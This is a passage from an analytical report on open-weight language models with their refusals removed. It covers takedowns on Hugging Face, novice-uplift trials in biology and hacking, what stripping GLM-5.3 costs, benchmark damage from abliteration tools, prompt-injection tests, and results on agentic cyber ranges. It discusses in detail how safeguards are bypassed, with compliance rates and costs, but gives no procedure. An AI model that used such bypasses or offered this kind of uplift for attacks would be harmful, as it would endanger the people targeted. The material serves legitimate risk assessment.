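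An application can still lower the skill requirement for people who never open GitHub. In 110 cases, the application's code mentions Telegram, a messaging service where the owner can offer the model as a bot that anyone can message. Users then only need to know how to send a message, but they depend on whoever runs the bot instead of hosting the model themselves.

### What takedowns achieve

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether the policy covers a model that has only had its refusals removed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped, and that it still hosted many in November.

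In early October, Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had openly marketed it for cyberattacks. A month later, the creator's account still offered another stripped GLM-5.3 to users who accepted certain conditions, along with an unrestricted version of a newer Kimi model. Other accounts kept advertising models for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. The case suggests that creators can keep a model online by changing how they describe it, but one removal is weak evidence of how the site applies its policy.

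Stricter enforcement would not remove existing copies. The second-largest of the three copying accounts, with 936 compressed models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected data on it. 10a Labs says copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, but doesn't report how many of the 936 a user could still find. The account had mostly compressed other people's models, so removing it would not have removed those originals.

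Copies of a model can survive a takedown even when nobody objects to it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site. Five contained a hidden program that gives an outsider control of the victim's computer, and two of those were models that an account had uploaded as "uncensored" a few days earlier. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but people had already downloaded the models 2,428 times, and one copy was still available on another registry. Malware this rare can't be much of a deterrent. Still, a beginner who downloads a file from an anonymous account has little ability to check it, and may not want to ask for help.

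A takedown can still make a model harder to find and install. If 10a Labs is right that convenience drives adoption, removing a model from a registry that lets users install it with one command should reduce casual use more than removing the original from its maker's page. The effect may not last, since someone else can repackage the same model. The developer of the automated tool also told NPR that work was under way to keep it accessible if hosting sites take such models down.

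Takedowns probably work better against very large models. Thousands of people can easily store a 4 GB file, but few will keep a spare copy of a 465 GB model, and fewer still can offer it for download. But the people who can run such a model are also the most likely to know where else to look for it.

### Getting a correct result

Most people can judge whether a fake image or a scam message looks convincing. Other kinds of misuse involve many steps, and an early mistake may stay hidden until the end. For these, the user has to know what to ask, recognise wrong answers and carry out the steps.

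Researchers test whether AI helps novices by giving some of them AI and others only the internet, and they call any improvement in performance uplift. Such trials are slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, the largest of its kind.

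In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience used either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

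The trial rules out a very large effect more convincingly than a modest one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing the whole sequence is the product of the chances for each task. Someone with a 50% chance of completing each of three tasks will finish all three only one time in eight. When so few people finish, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

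Partial results were more favourable to AI. 69% of participants with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants also had easier work than a real attacker would, because the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials.

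One explanation for the low success rate was that novices lacked the hands-on skill that comes only with practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. They re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones, and 27 people in the group used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did.

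The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41%, about twice what the original figures imply. That may be too high, because people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at this stage anyway. Choosing the pieces was a purely computational problem, and the participants didn't know enough biology to notice the model's mistake. An expert using the same model might have caught it.

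Overconfidence makes such errors harder to catch. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on biology problems that need only a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which the paper reports as 4.16 times more accurate (apparently a ratio of odds). But when novices using AI said they were completely certain, they scored only about 45% on average. The models often did better alone than with a novice. On one molecular biology test, they scored 49% by themselves, while novices using them scored 25%. The novices were evidently failing to elicit the models' best answers or overruling correct ones.

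Practice with chatbots doesn't necessarily solve this. Before the laboratory trial, all participants had four hours of training in using AI, and heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells. By the end, the AI group considered the models less helpful than they had in the second week, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to learn from text.

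### How far the trials apply to stripped models

None of these trials gave novices a stripped open-weight model. Participants in the laboratory trial used closed models with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and the tasks were ordinary laboratory work that a model has little reason to refuse. Refusals therefore contributed little to their poor results, and a stripped model of the same ability would probably not have helped them much more.

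In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Refusals had little effect, so removing them could have added little. However, some participants had experience testing AI models, and the questions concerned knowledge with legitimate uses. Someone who openly asked for help with a weapon might have been refused more often.

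Refusals were more of a nuisance in a trial of hacking skills. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 participants to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish, and gave half of them access to leading closed models. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. A stripped model would have saved that fifth of the AI group some time and frustration. It would not have made up for missing skill, because almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, though most of the estimates in the trial were not statistically significant. AI helped most at the beginning, by getting novices started.

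The study closest to a direct comparison used a closed model. In 2024, Anthropic tested 30 experts with both the ordinary Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" version, which it had not trained to refuse requests. The study found no significant uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a review of trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Claude 3 is now very old, so this result reveals little about what a current model without refusals could add.

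One small trial did use open-weight models, with their refusals intact. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-release test of the company's model Beam, in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Both models answered at least 60% of the questions correctly on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Yet 17 of the 20 participants scored zero on the planning task. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi group's combined total.

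Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That fits the typical result, but the Kimi user who did unusually well matters if the concern is a rare catastrophe, because many people could try and only one would have to succeed. Twenty participants are too few to estimate how often someone would do that well, and nobody checked whether the user's plan would work in a laboratory. Beam's users may have done worse than Kimi's partly because Beam refused more requests. In a separate test, Beam declined 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 declined no more than 36%. If refusals explain part of the gap, stripping Beam would remove some of its apparent safety advantage.

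Newer models take less skill to use. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the laboratory trial, and that they respond better to badly written questions. Open-weight models have improved too. They trail closed models by around four months, so the best of them should now be more capable than the closed models of mid-2025. A repeat of the trial with a stripped open model might therefore find more uplift than the original did, even though closed models would still be ahead. Even with better advice, users would still need a laboratory and the manual skill to work in it.

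When a task is done on a computer, the model can also carry out the steps itself. RAND, the research institute that ran the hacking trial, later compared AI agents with the human participants. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI as of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. If open-weight models trail the leading models by six to seven months in cyber abilities, as Epoch AI estimated, they should have reached that level by about November 2026. A novice would then need much less knowledge of hacking, but would still have to connect the stripped model to the tools that let it act.

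## What removing refusals costs, and what it does to quality

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and refusal removal edits the model's weights to undo this. The edit takes computing time and can damage the model's other abilities. People whose requests the original model would have answered don't need the edit, so these drawbacks don't affect them.

### When the original model already complies

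In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the model's trained-in refusals intact. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that had a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known ways of getting round refusals. But it never refused in ten other tasks, where it had to work step by step towards an attack on a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser, in runs of up to 300 turns.

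The two results are compatible. Security researchers build attacks like these to prove that a flaw is serious, so the tasks look like legitimate work. An attacker can describe a task in the same way, and so would gain little from a copy with its refusals removed. NIST reports that the larger Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations when CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it.

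In biology GLM-5.2 was somewhat more guarded. It answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models that CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The public tricks for getting past its refusals often made its answers less detailed, so a person who used one might get a reply and still learn less. A stripped copy would therefore probably offer more to someone with biological questions than to someone who wants help with hacking. (CAISI graded how fully the model answered these questions and did not check whether the answers were right.)

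*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on the next model in the series, found that attackers could bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. According to Vonk's breakdown, Anthropic tried three methods, 50 times per variant. The model complied 64% and 92% of the time with the two that left its weights alone, and 100% of the time with refusal removal. For someone who already runs GLM-5.3 on their own machine, removing its refusals therefore raised compliance by only eight percentage points over the next best method.

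Fasano and colleagues add that the attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, customers of Anthropic's service can attempt only one of the three methods, because the other two require control of the machine or the weights. Claude refused in the case that Anthropic could test. The contrast is due as much to who holds the weights as to how well each company trained its model to refuse.

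Anthropic's report describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", although the model refused more than 90% of direct, clearly harmful requests. Those refusals stop a person who asks once, in plain words, and gives up. Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks after the August launch to finish its safety evaluation and hardening. Vonk thinks Anthropic's and Z.ai's accounts can both be true, because whatever Z.ai added in those two weeks turned out to be removable.

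### What it cost to strip GLM-5.3

Anthropic spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, removing GLM-5.3's refusals, according to Vonk. Afterwards the model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, and its performance on science questions did not fall. Anthropic estimated that a team experienced in such work would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

Both prices are based on $2 per GPU-hour. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74, they rise to about $6,000 and $1,650. The work would take eleven and a half days on one server of eight GPUs, or just over three days for the experienced team. These figures cover only machine time, and people who can modify a model of 744 billion parameters usually expect to be paid. Anyone who can afford to run GLM-5.3 for a fortnight can afford the computing time to remove its refusals. Most people don't need to do this themselves, since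 modified versions were online within days of the release.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test the model's successors. Vonk remarks that this can be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time". Nvidia also has a commercial interest, in open models, because it sells the chips that people would run them on. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a news article, names Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as an advocate of more open American models.

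This interest probably doesn't undermine the claim that removal is cheap. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the experiment, and other people quickly posted modified versions, which suggests that they didn't find it prohibitively expensive. The evidence that quality survived is weaker. Science questions test one kind of ability, and a small loss is easy to miss even in that ability. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, the model's score of 91.4% had a standard error of two points. If Anthropic used a test of about that length, a fall of two or three points could have looked like noise.

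Removing refusals from a small model costs very little in computing. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found that removal took between about two minutes and just under two hours per model on a data-center GPU, which costs a few dollars at most. Testing the result properly took longer, with a full set of benchmarks on one 7-billion-parameter model needing four to six GPU-hours. A hobbyist who modifies dozens of models therefore has a reason to skip the tests, and people who download one of those models may not know how the edit changed it.

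### What happens to test scores

Young ran four removal tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to fit on many home computers. Not every tool worked on every model, and full scores from before and after removal exist for three models and three of the tools. The scores come from three standard tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, so it mostly measures knowledge. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. GSM8K consists of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, with no answer choices to pick from.

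| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | HellaSwag before | HellaSwag after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.4% | 49.0–49.4% | 77.8% | 77.6–78.0% | 44.6% | 40.1–44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7% | 59.0–59.5% | 83.3% | 83.1–83.4% | 48.5% | 47.6–48.4% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 68.0% | 66.5–68.0% | 78.6% | 77.1–78.5% | 70.9% | 52.1–72.4% |

The "after" columns give the range across the three tools. No score for knowledge (MMLU) or common sense (HellaSwag) changed by more than 1.6 points. Arithmetic usually held up too, but one tool lowered Yi-1.5 9B's GSM8K score by 18.8 points, more than a quarter of the original, while another raised it by 1.5. Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain may be chance, but the loss is far too large to be.

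Averages hide how unevenly removing refusals damages models. Across the nine combinations of model and tool, the mean loss on GSM8K is 2.7 points, but the median is only 0.4. Seven scores changed by about 1.5 points or less, one fell by 4.5 and one by 18.8. Averaging across different tests also hides large losses on individual tests. The badly damaged copy of Yi lost an average of 7.3 points across the three tests but only 1.6 on MMLU, so a person who had run only MMLU would have concluded that the removal had gone well.

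Arithmetic is a sensitive test because each step depends on the ones before it. One early slip spoils the answer, whereas a multiple-choice question takes only one correct choice, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle mathematics may overlap with those that handle refusal. Even if they do, the damage was avoidable, because two other tools left the same model's arithmetic intact. Each result comes from a single run, so nobody knows whether the same tool would do the same harm to the same model again. The rare large losses still deserve to be taken seriously, because harmful projects that take many steps resemble GSM8K more closely than MMLU.

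Some removal software uses a quicker check called KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's predictions have moved from the original's on harmless prompts. If the original gives each possible next token *i* a probability P(i), and the edited model gives it Q(i), then:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of P(i) × log(P(i) ÷ Q(i))

The divergence between the original and modified models is zero when they predict identically. Young treats values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1 as a significant shift. But with the tool that did the most damage, a lower divergence did not reliably mean a smaller loss on GSM8K, a math benchmark. DeepSeek 7B had a divergence of 0.043 and lost 4.5 points, Mistral 7B had 0.317 and lost 0.2, and Yi had 0.248 and lost 18.8. Young measured the divergence on the first token of each reply, and errors in a calculation come later.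 A low divergence is therefore weak evidence to a downloader that the model has kept its abilities.

Tests of a larger model found a different kind of damage. *What does abliteration actually cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with a stripped copy that somebody else had published. The stripped copy did worse on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers the truth to false answers that many people believe, such as old wives' tales and conspiracy theories. The score fell from 40.3% to 34.5% on the version that asks a model to pick the single true answer from a list, and from 58.3% to 51.4% on the version that measures how much probability it gives to all the true answers together. On MMLU the difference was small enough to be noise. The post concluded that one test is not enough to judge how much removing refusals harms a model, and Young's arithmetic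 results support this.

The loss might come from a careless removal procedure. A follow-up, *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, gives 75% odds that a more careful removal would reduce it to about 1.4 points, because a 72-billion-parameter model lost only 1 to 1.4 points on TruthfulQA after a cleaner procedure. If the loss barely changed, the follow-up would treat that as evidence that this model cannot lose its refusals without losing some truthfulness. Either result would apply to only one model, and Young's results already show that the choice of tool can make a difference of 20 points on one model and less than one point on another.

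The original post also raises the possibility that TruthfulQA scores fall more than MMLU scores because TruthfulQA's questions are more closely related to refusal. Declining to repeat an attractive falsehood may have something in common with declining a request. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes between an edited model that has lost a fact and one that still represents the fact but gives the wrong answer. The distinction matters to anyone hoping to repair the model, but the user gets a wrong answer either way.

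### Fewer words of doubt

A stripped model can keep its test scores and still give different advice. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in a task with nothing to refuse. Two open-weight models, one from Google with 26 billion parameters and one from Alibaba with 30 billion, were prompted to act as the research director of an investment fund, as was a stripped copy of each. All four received the same briefings about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the following week. They made 21,600 predictions covering 18 weeks and never refused.

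Whether a share price rises or falls in a given week is close to random, so no model could predict it well through skill. A consistent difference between the original and the stripped copy therefore reflects a change in inclination. The stripped Google model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Alibaba model 7.4 points more often. The market's rise over the period can't explain the gap, because both versions of each model had the same evidence. The gap also persisted in weeks when the market fell, at 9 points for the Google model and 10 for Alibaba's.

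With each prediction, the model had to write a short confession arguing against its own decision. In these confessions, the Google model with refusals removed used about a quarter fewer words of uncertainty per hundred words than the original, and the Alibaba model with refusals removed used over 60% fewer. Both modified models used more phrases such as "although" and "despite" and wrote slightly more. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.008 in the Google model and rose by 0.109 in the Alibaba model.

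The optimism result is the most reliable, since Fafuła committed to testing it before collecting the data. The list of uncertainty words was chosen after the run, so that result could more easily be luck, though a shorter list gave the same result. The same person had stripped both models, and another person's method might change them differently. The study also used only one task, in one language, with the model in one role. A model that is more optimistic about Polish shares when playing a research director might be equally optimistic about a plan for a chemical synthesis, but nobody has tested that.

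The stripped models were no better at predicting prices, though someone who compared one of them with its original only while the market was rising could have concluded that removing refusals had improved it. When the index of large companies rose, the stripped Google model's predictions earned 0.57% a week while the original lost 0.04%. When the index fell, the stripped model lost 0.61% and the original gained 0.05%.

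### Stripped models that still refuse

The models in Sokhansanj's 2025 survey had labels such as "uncensored" but still declined about a quarter of unsafe requests, so a user who downloads one at random may get a model that refuses.

When Young used one tool to remove refusals, the number left among 100 harmful requests ranged from 2 to 54 across eight models. Some of these were not really refusals, because Young counted any reply that contained phrases such as "I cannot" or "illegal", and a model may give a warning and then answer in full. Across 900 replies, this method classed 72% as compliant, while a program trained to recognise refusals classed 96% as compliant. If other surveys count refusals in a similar way, they also overstate how often stripped models still refuse.

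Young found that the models that still refused most after an edit to remove refusals were generally also the ones whose predictions had moved furthest from the original's, with a correlation of 0.87, though over only eight models. Two of them still refused 42 and 54 requests out of 100 and had divergences above 1.6. Some models evidently resist removal, and pushing harder changes their other behaviour while leaving many refusals in place.

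Anthropic's result of 2% to 12% for GLM-5.3 is thus better than the typical download offers, as expected when specialists use 2,200 GPU-hours on a single model. A leftover refusal is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because the user can ask again or try another copy without any provider noticing. It still wastes time and may convince an impatient user that none of these models work.

### Four reasons for a poor answer

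A stripped model may give a bad answer for reasons other than the removal of its refusals. Quantization may have degraded the copy, the model may be too small for the task, or the task may still be beyond even the best open-weight models. Isolating the effect of removal requires comparing the stripped model with its own original at the same precision. A disappointed user would instead compare it with a leading chatbot, which can't separate the four causes.

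Quantization to 8 bits appears to reduce quality very little. CAISI tested the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, which seems to be the one Z.ai serves to its own customers, and reproduced the developer's published scores on two benchmarks. Compressing further is riskier, and the effect depends on the method. Fafuła's pilot study used models that stored both their weights and intermediate results in 4 bits. When asked the same question five times, these models contradicted themselves on 45% of questions, compared with 5% to 9% in the full-precision study that followed. Fafuła attributes most of the pilot's instability to the combination of compression and a more complicated prompt, without separating their effects. Home users usually compress only the weights, so most of them probably lose less quality than the pilot did.

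The pilot also appeared to show, wrongly, that removing refusals eliminates a model's low-confidence answers. Fafuła had compressed the original and the stripped copy with different software. With both at full precision, the stripped Google model gave more low-confidence answers than the original. Fafuła later discarded and repeated another run because the stripped copy included an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. The way a question is laid out also affects scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, a loss about as large as refusal removal caused on TruthfulQA. A user who gets such details wrong may well blame the removal for the model's worse answers.

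How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones varies widely with the task. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 was four points behind the best American model that CAISI tested. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and the best American model scored 80.1%. A composite score would place GLM-5.2 several months behind, which would overstate the lag on exam questions and understate it on long programming jobs.

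Smaller models lag even further behind. Epoch AI's estimates from 2025 imply that models small enough for a gaming GPU were three to nine months behind the best open-weight models of any size. Many home users have less memory than such a GPU, so the models they can run are further behind still.

For a typical user, who runs a stripped model on a laptop or gaming computer, small size is therefore probably the largest of the four causes. A person who rents a server for GLM-5.3 avoids most of that loss and is left mainly with the lag. Removing refusals usually does much less damage than either. The exception is a botched copy like Yi's, which lost more on arithmetic than a home model typically loses by being small, and a novice can't easily tell a botched copy from a good one.

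### Why confident errors hurt novices most

An expert can often spot a wrong answer by reading it, but a novice has to rely on other signs, most obviously how confident the answer sounds. The TruthfulQA results indicate that removing refusals makes a model somewhat more likely to state popular falsehoods, and in Fafuła's study removal reduced expressions of doubt. If both happen together, a novice would get more wrong answers with fewer warnings. The two findings come from different models, so how often that happens is unknown.

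Small changes in the error rate add up over a long task. Suppose a project takes ten steps, the original model gets each one wrong 5% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A novice who catches no mistakes succeeds 60% of the time. An expert who catches four in five succeeds 90% of the time. If a poor removal of refusals doubles the error rate, the novice's chance drops to 35% and the expert's to 82%. The numbers are invented, but as long as experts catch more mistakes, the same damage lowers a novice's chance of success more than an expert's.

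Novices in the biology trials often failed to notice a model's mistakes, even though those models still had whatever caution their training had given them.

A user could give the harmless parts of a plan to a closed model with safeguards, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. This would reduce mistakes in those parts, but any mistakes in the harmful step would remain.

A model's confident mistakes protect people better against amateur biology than against amateur hacking, because mistakes in code are easier to find and fix. A faulty program fails as soon as somebody runs it, and the error message usually shows where to look. Cells may take days to die from bad advice, and their death doesn't show what went wrong. The difference is greater when the model can run the program, read the error message and try again without the novice's help.

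## Connecting a model to tools so that it can act

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to run programs and pass back results such as error messages. Nathan Lambert counted the harness among the things that downloading a model doesn't supply. How much this hinders misuse depends on how hard it is to get a good harness and how well open-weight models work inside one.

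### What a harness does

The harness first sends the model the task and a list of tools, with a description of each. The model replies with an answer or with a request to use a tool, written in a fixed format. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The cycle repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on time or tokens. Long tasks can take hundreds of cycles.

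Someone who hosts their own model has to assemble all the parts that come ready-made in a commercial agent product such as Anthropic's Claude Code, though free software now provides most of them.

| Part | What a commercial product supplies | What a self-hoster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | The provider's servers | A suitable machine and free serving software |
| Web search | A search service, usually included | An account with a search company, or a limited free service |
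| Code execution | An isolated machine where mistakes do no lasting damage | Free software that isolates programs, and some care |
| File access | Built in | Built into most free harnesses |
| Memory | Automatic summaries once a task outgrows the context window | The same feature in free harnesses, of uneven quality |
| Error recovery | Retries and checks that the company has refined over many customers' runs | Basic retries in free harnesses, and the rest by trial and error |
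| Fit between model and harness | A developer that trains and tests the two together | Correct settings, which the user has to check |

Professionals use the free parts too. Companies serve models to their customers with vLLM and SGLang. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away Inspect, its software for testing models and agents. CAISI used Inspect to rebuild a test of hacking ability for its assessment of GLM-5.2.

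An open-weight model can also run inside a harness that a competitor built. According to the business news site KrASIA, GLM-5.3 came second on FrontierSWE, a software engineering test, while running in Claude Code. A harness is much harder to withhold than a model. Anthropic can keep the weights of Mythos on its own servers, but Claude Code runs on its customers' computers.

Connecting a model to tools is ordinary programming with nothing harmful in it, so a commercial chatbot with safeguards will help with it. The strong model in the experiment by Jones and colleagues likewise did the harmless part of the work.

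Searching the web means sending queries to a company that has indexed it, so a person who self-hosts to keep requests private gives up some of that privacy. The model and harness can also be mismatched without any obvious sign. For example, an outdated formatting file like the one that spoiled Fafuła's run can garble an agent's tool requests, and the user may blame the model.

An agent also reads text written by strangers, which may contain hidden commands. CAISI planted such commands in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks took control of GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Commercial providers can add filters against these attacks, but people who host a model themselves rely on the model's own resistance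 unless they add filters too. In principle, a company under attack could use hidden commands against an intruder's agent.

Attackers already use free agent software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the attack is better evidence about agent software than about open-weight models.

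### How errors add up over a long task

Getting a harness to run is easier than getting a model to finish a long job in it. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt, then:

chance of finishing n steps = pⁿ

The table applies this to 32 steps, the length of a simulated attack that the British and American governments both use to test models.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
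|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

A model that succeeds 95% of the time on single steps scores almost as well on a single-step test as one that succeeds 99% of the time, but it finishes the long task only about a quarter as often.

Real agents can recover from mistakes. If a model gets 5% of steps wrong and the harness helps it notice and fix four out of five of those errors, the effective error rate falls to 1%, and the chance of finishing rises from 19% to 72% with no change to the model. Error recovery may therefore be the most valuable part of a commercial product, and it also takes the most testing to get right.

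The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that failures are random. If the model cannot do one of the steps, it will fail there every time, and neither retries nor a better memory will help.

### How long open models take to catch up

AISI tested open-weight models as agents in July 2026 and compared two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

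The study included 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does). AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

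The rest of the study used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Its attack path has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

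AISI estimated from GLM-5.2's results that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking ability. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. AISI considers the cyber ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

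In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI cautions that a model may stall like this because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a plan over such a long task. The difference matters for misuse because a harness that keeps better notes might compensate for weak planning, and anyone could then download that harness. Making up for missing skill requires a better model or a human expert.

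The runs were cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is presumably so cheap because an agent resends the conversation at every turn, and DeepSeek charges very little for text its servers have already processed. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

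A person could therefore buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus, though the extra runs are of little use if the model always gets stuck at the same place. These prices are for shared services, and a lone user renting GPUs would usually pay much more.

Later in July, the two governments' institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, and the best two finished six and seven times out of ten.

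By the formula above, finishing one run in ten takes a success rate of about 93% per step, and finishing seven in ten takes about 99%. A gap of six percentage points per step, or roughly six times as many errors, is enough to produce the difference. But TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that the steps are not equal units of work, and that the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The results fit this description. A model that was equally likely to fail at every step and reached step 17 on average would finish about a quarter of its runs, and Kimi K3 finished a tenth. (With only ten runs, its true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to over 40%.)

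The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, doesn't penalise an agent for setting off alarms, and contains an attack path that its designers built in. Real companies' networks vary widely in how closely they resemble it, and the result is most worrying for companies with nobody monitoring their networks.

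The apparent size of the lag depends on the measure. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", and GPT-5.5 was the second, with two completions in ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both models date from April 2026 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the lag on this milestone was only three months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, while AISI found it five months behind on narrow hacking tasks. Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber abilities falls between these, at six to seven months.

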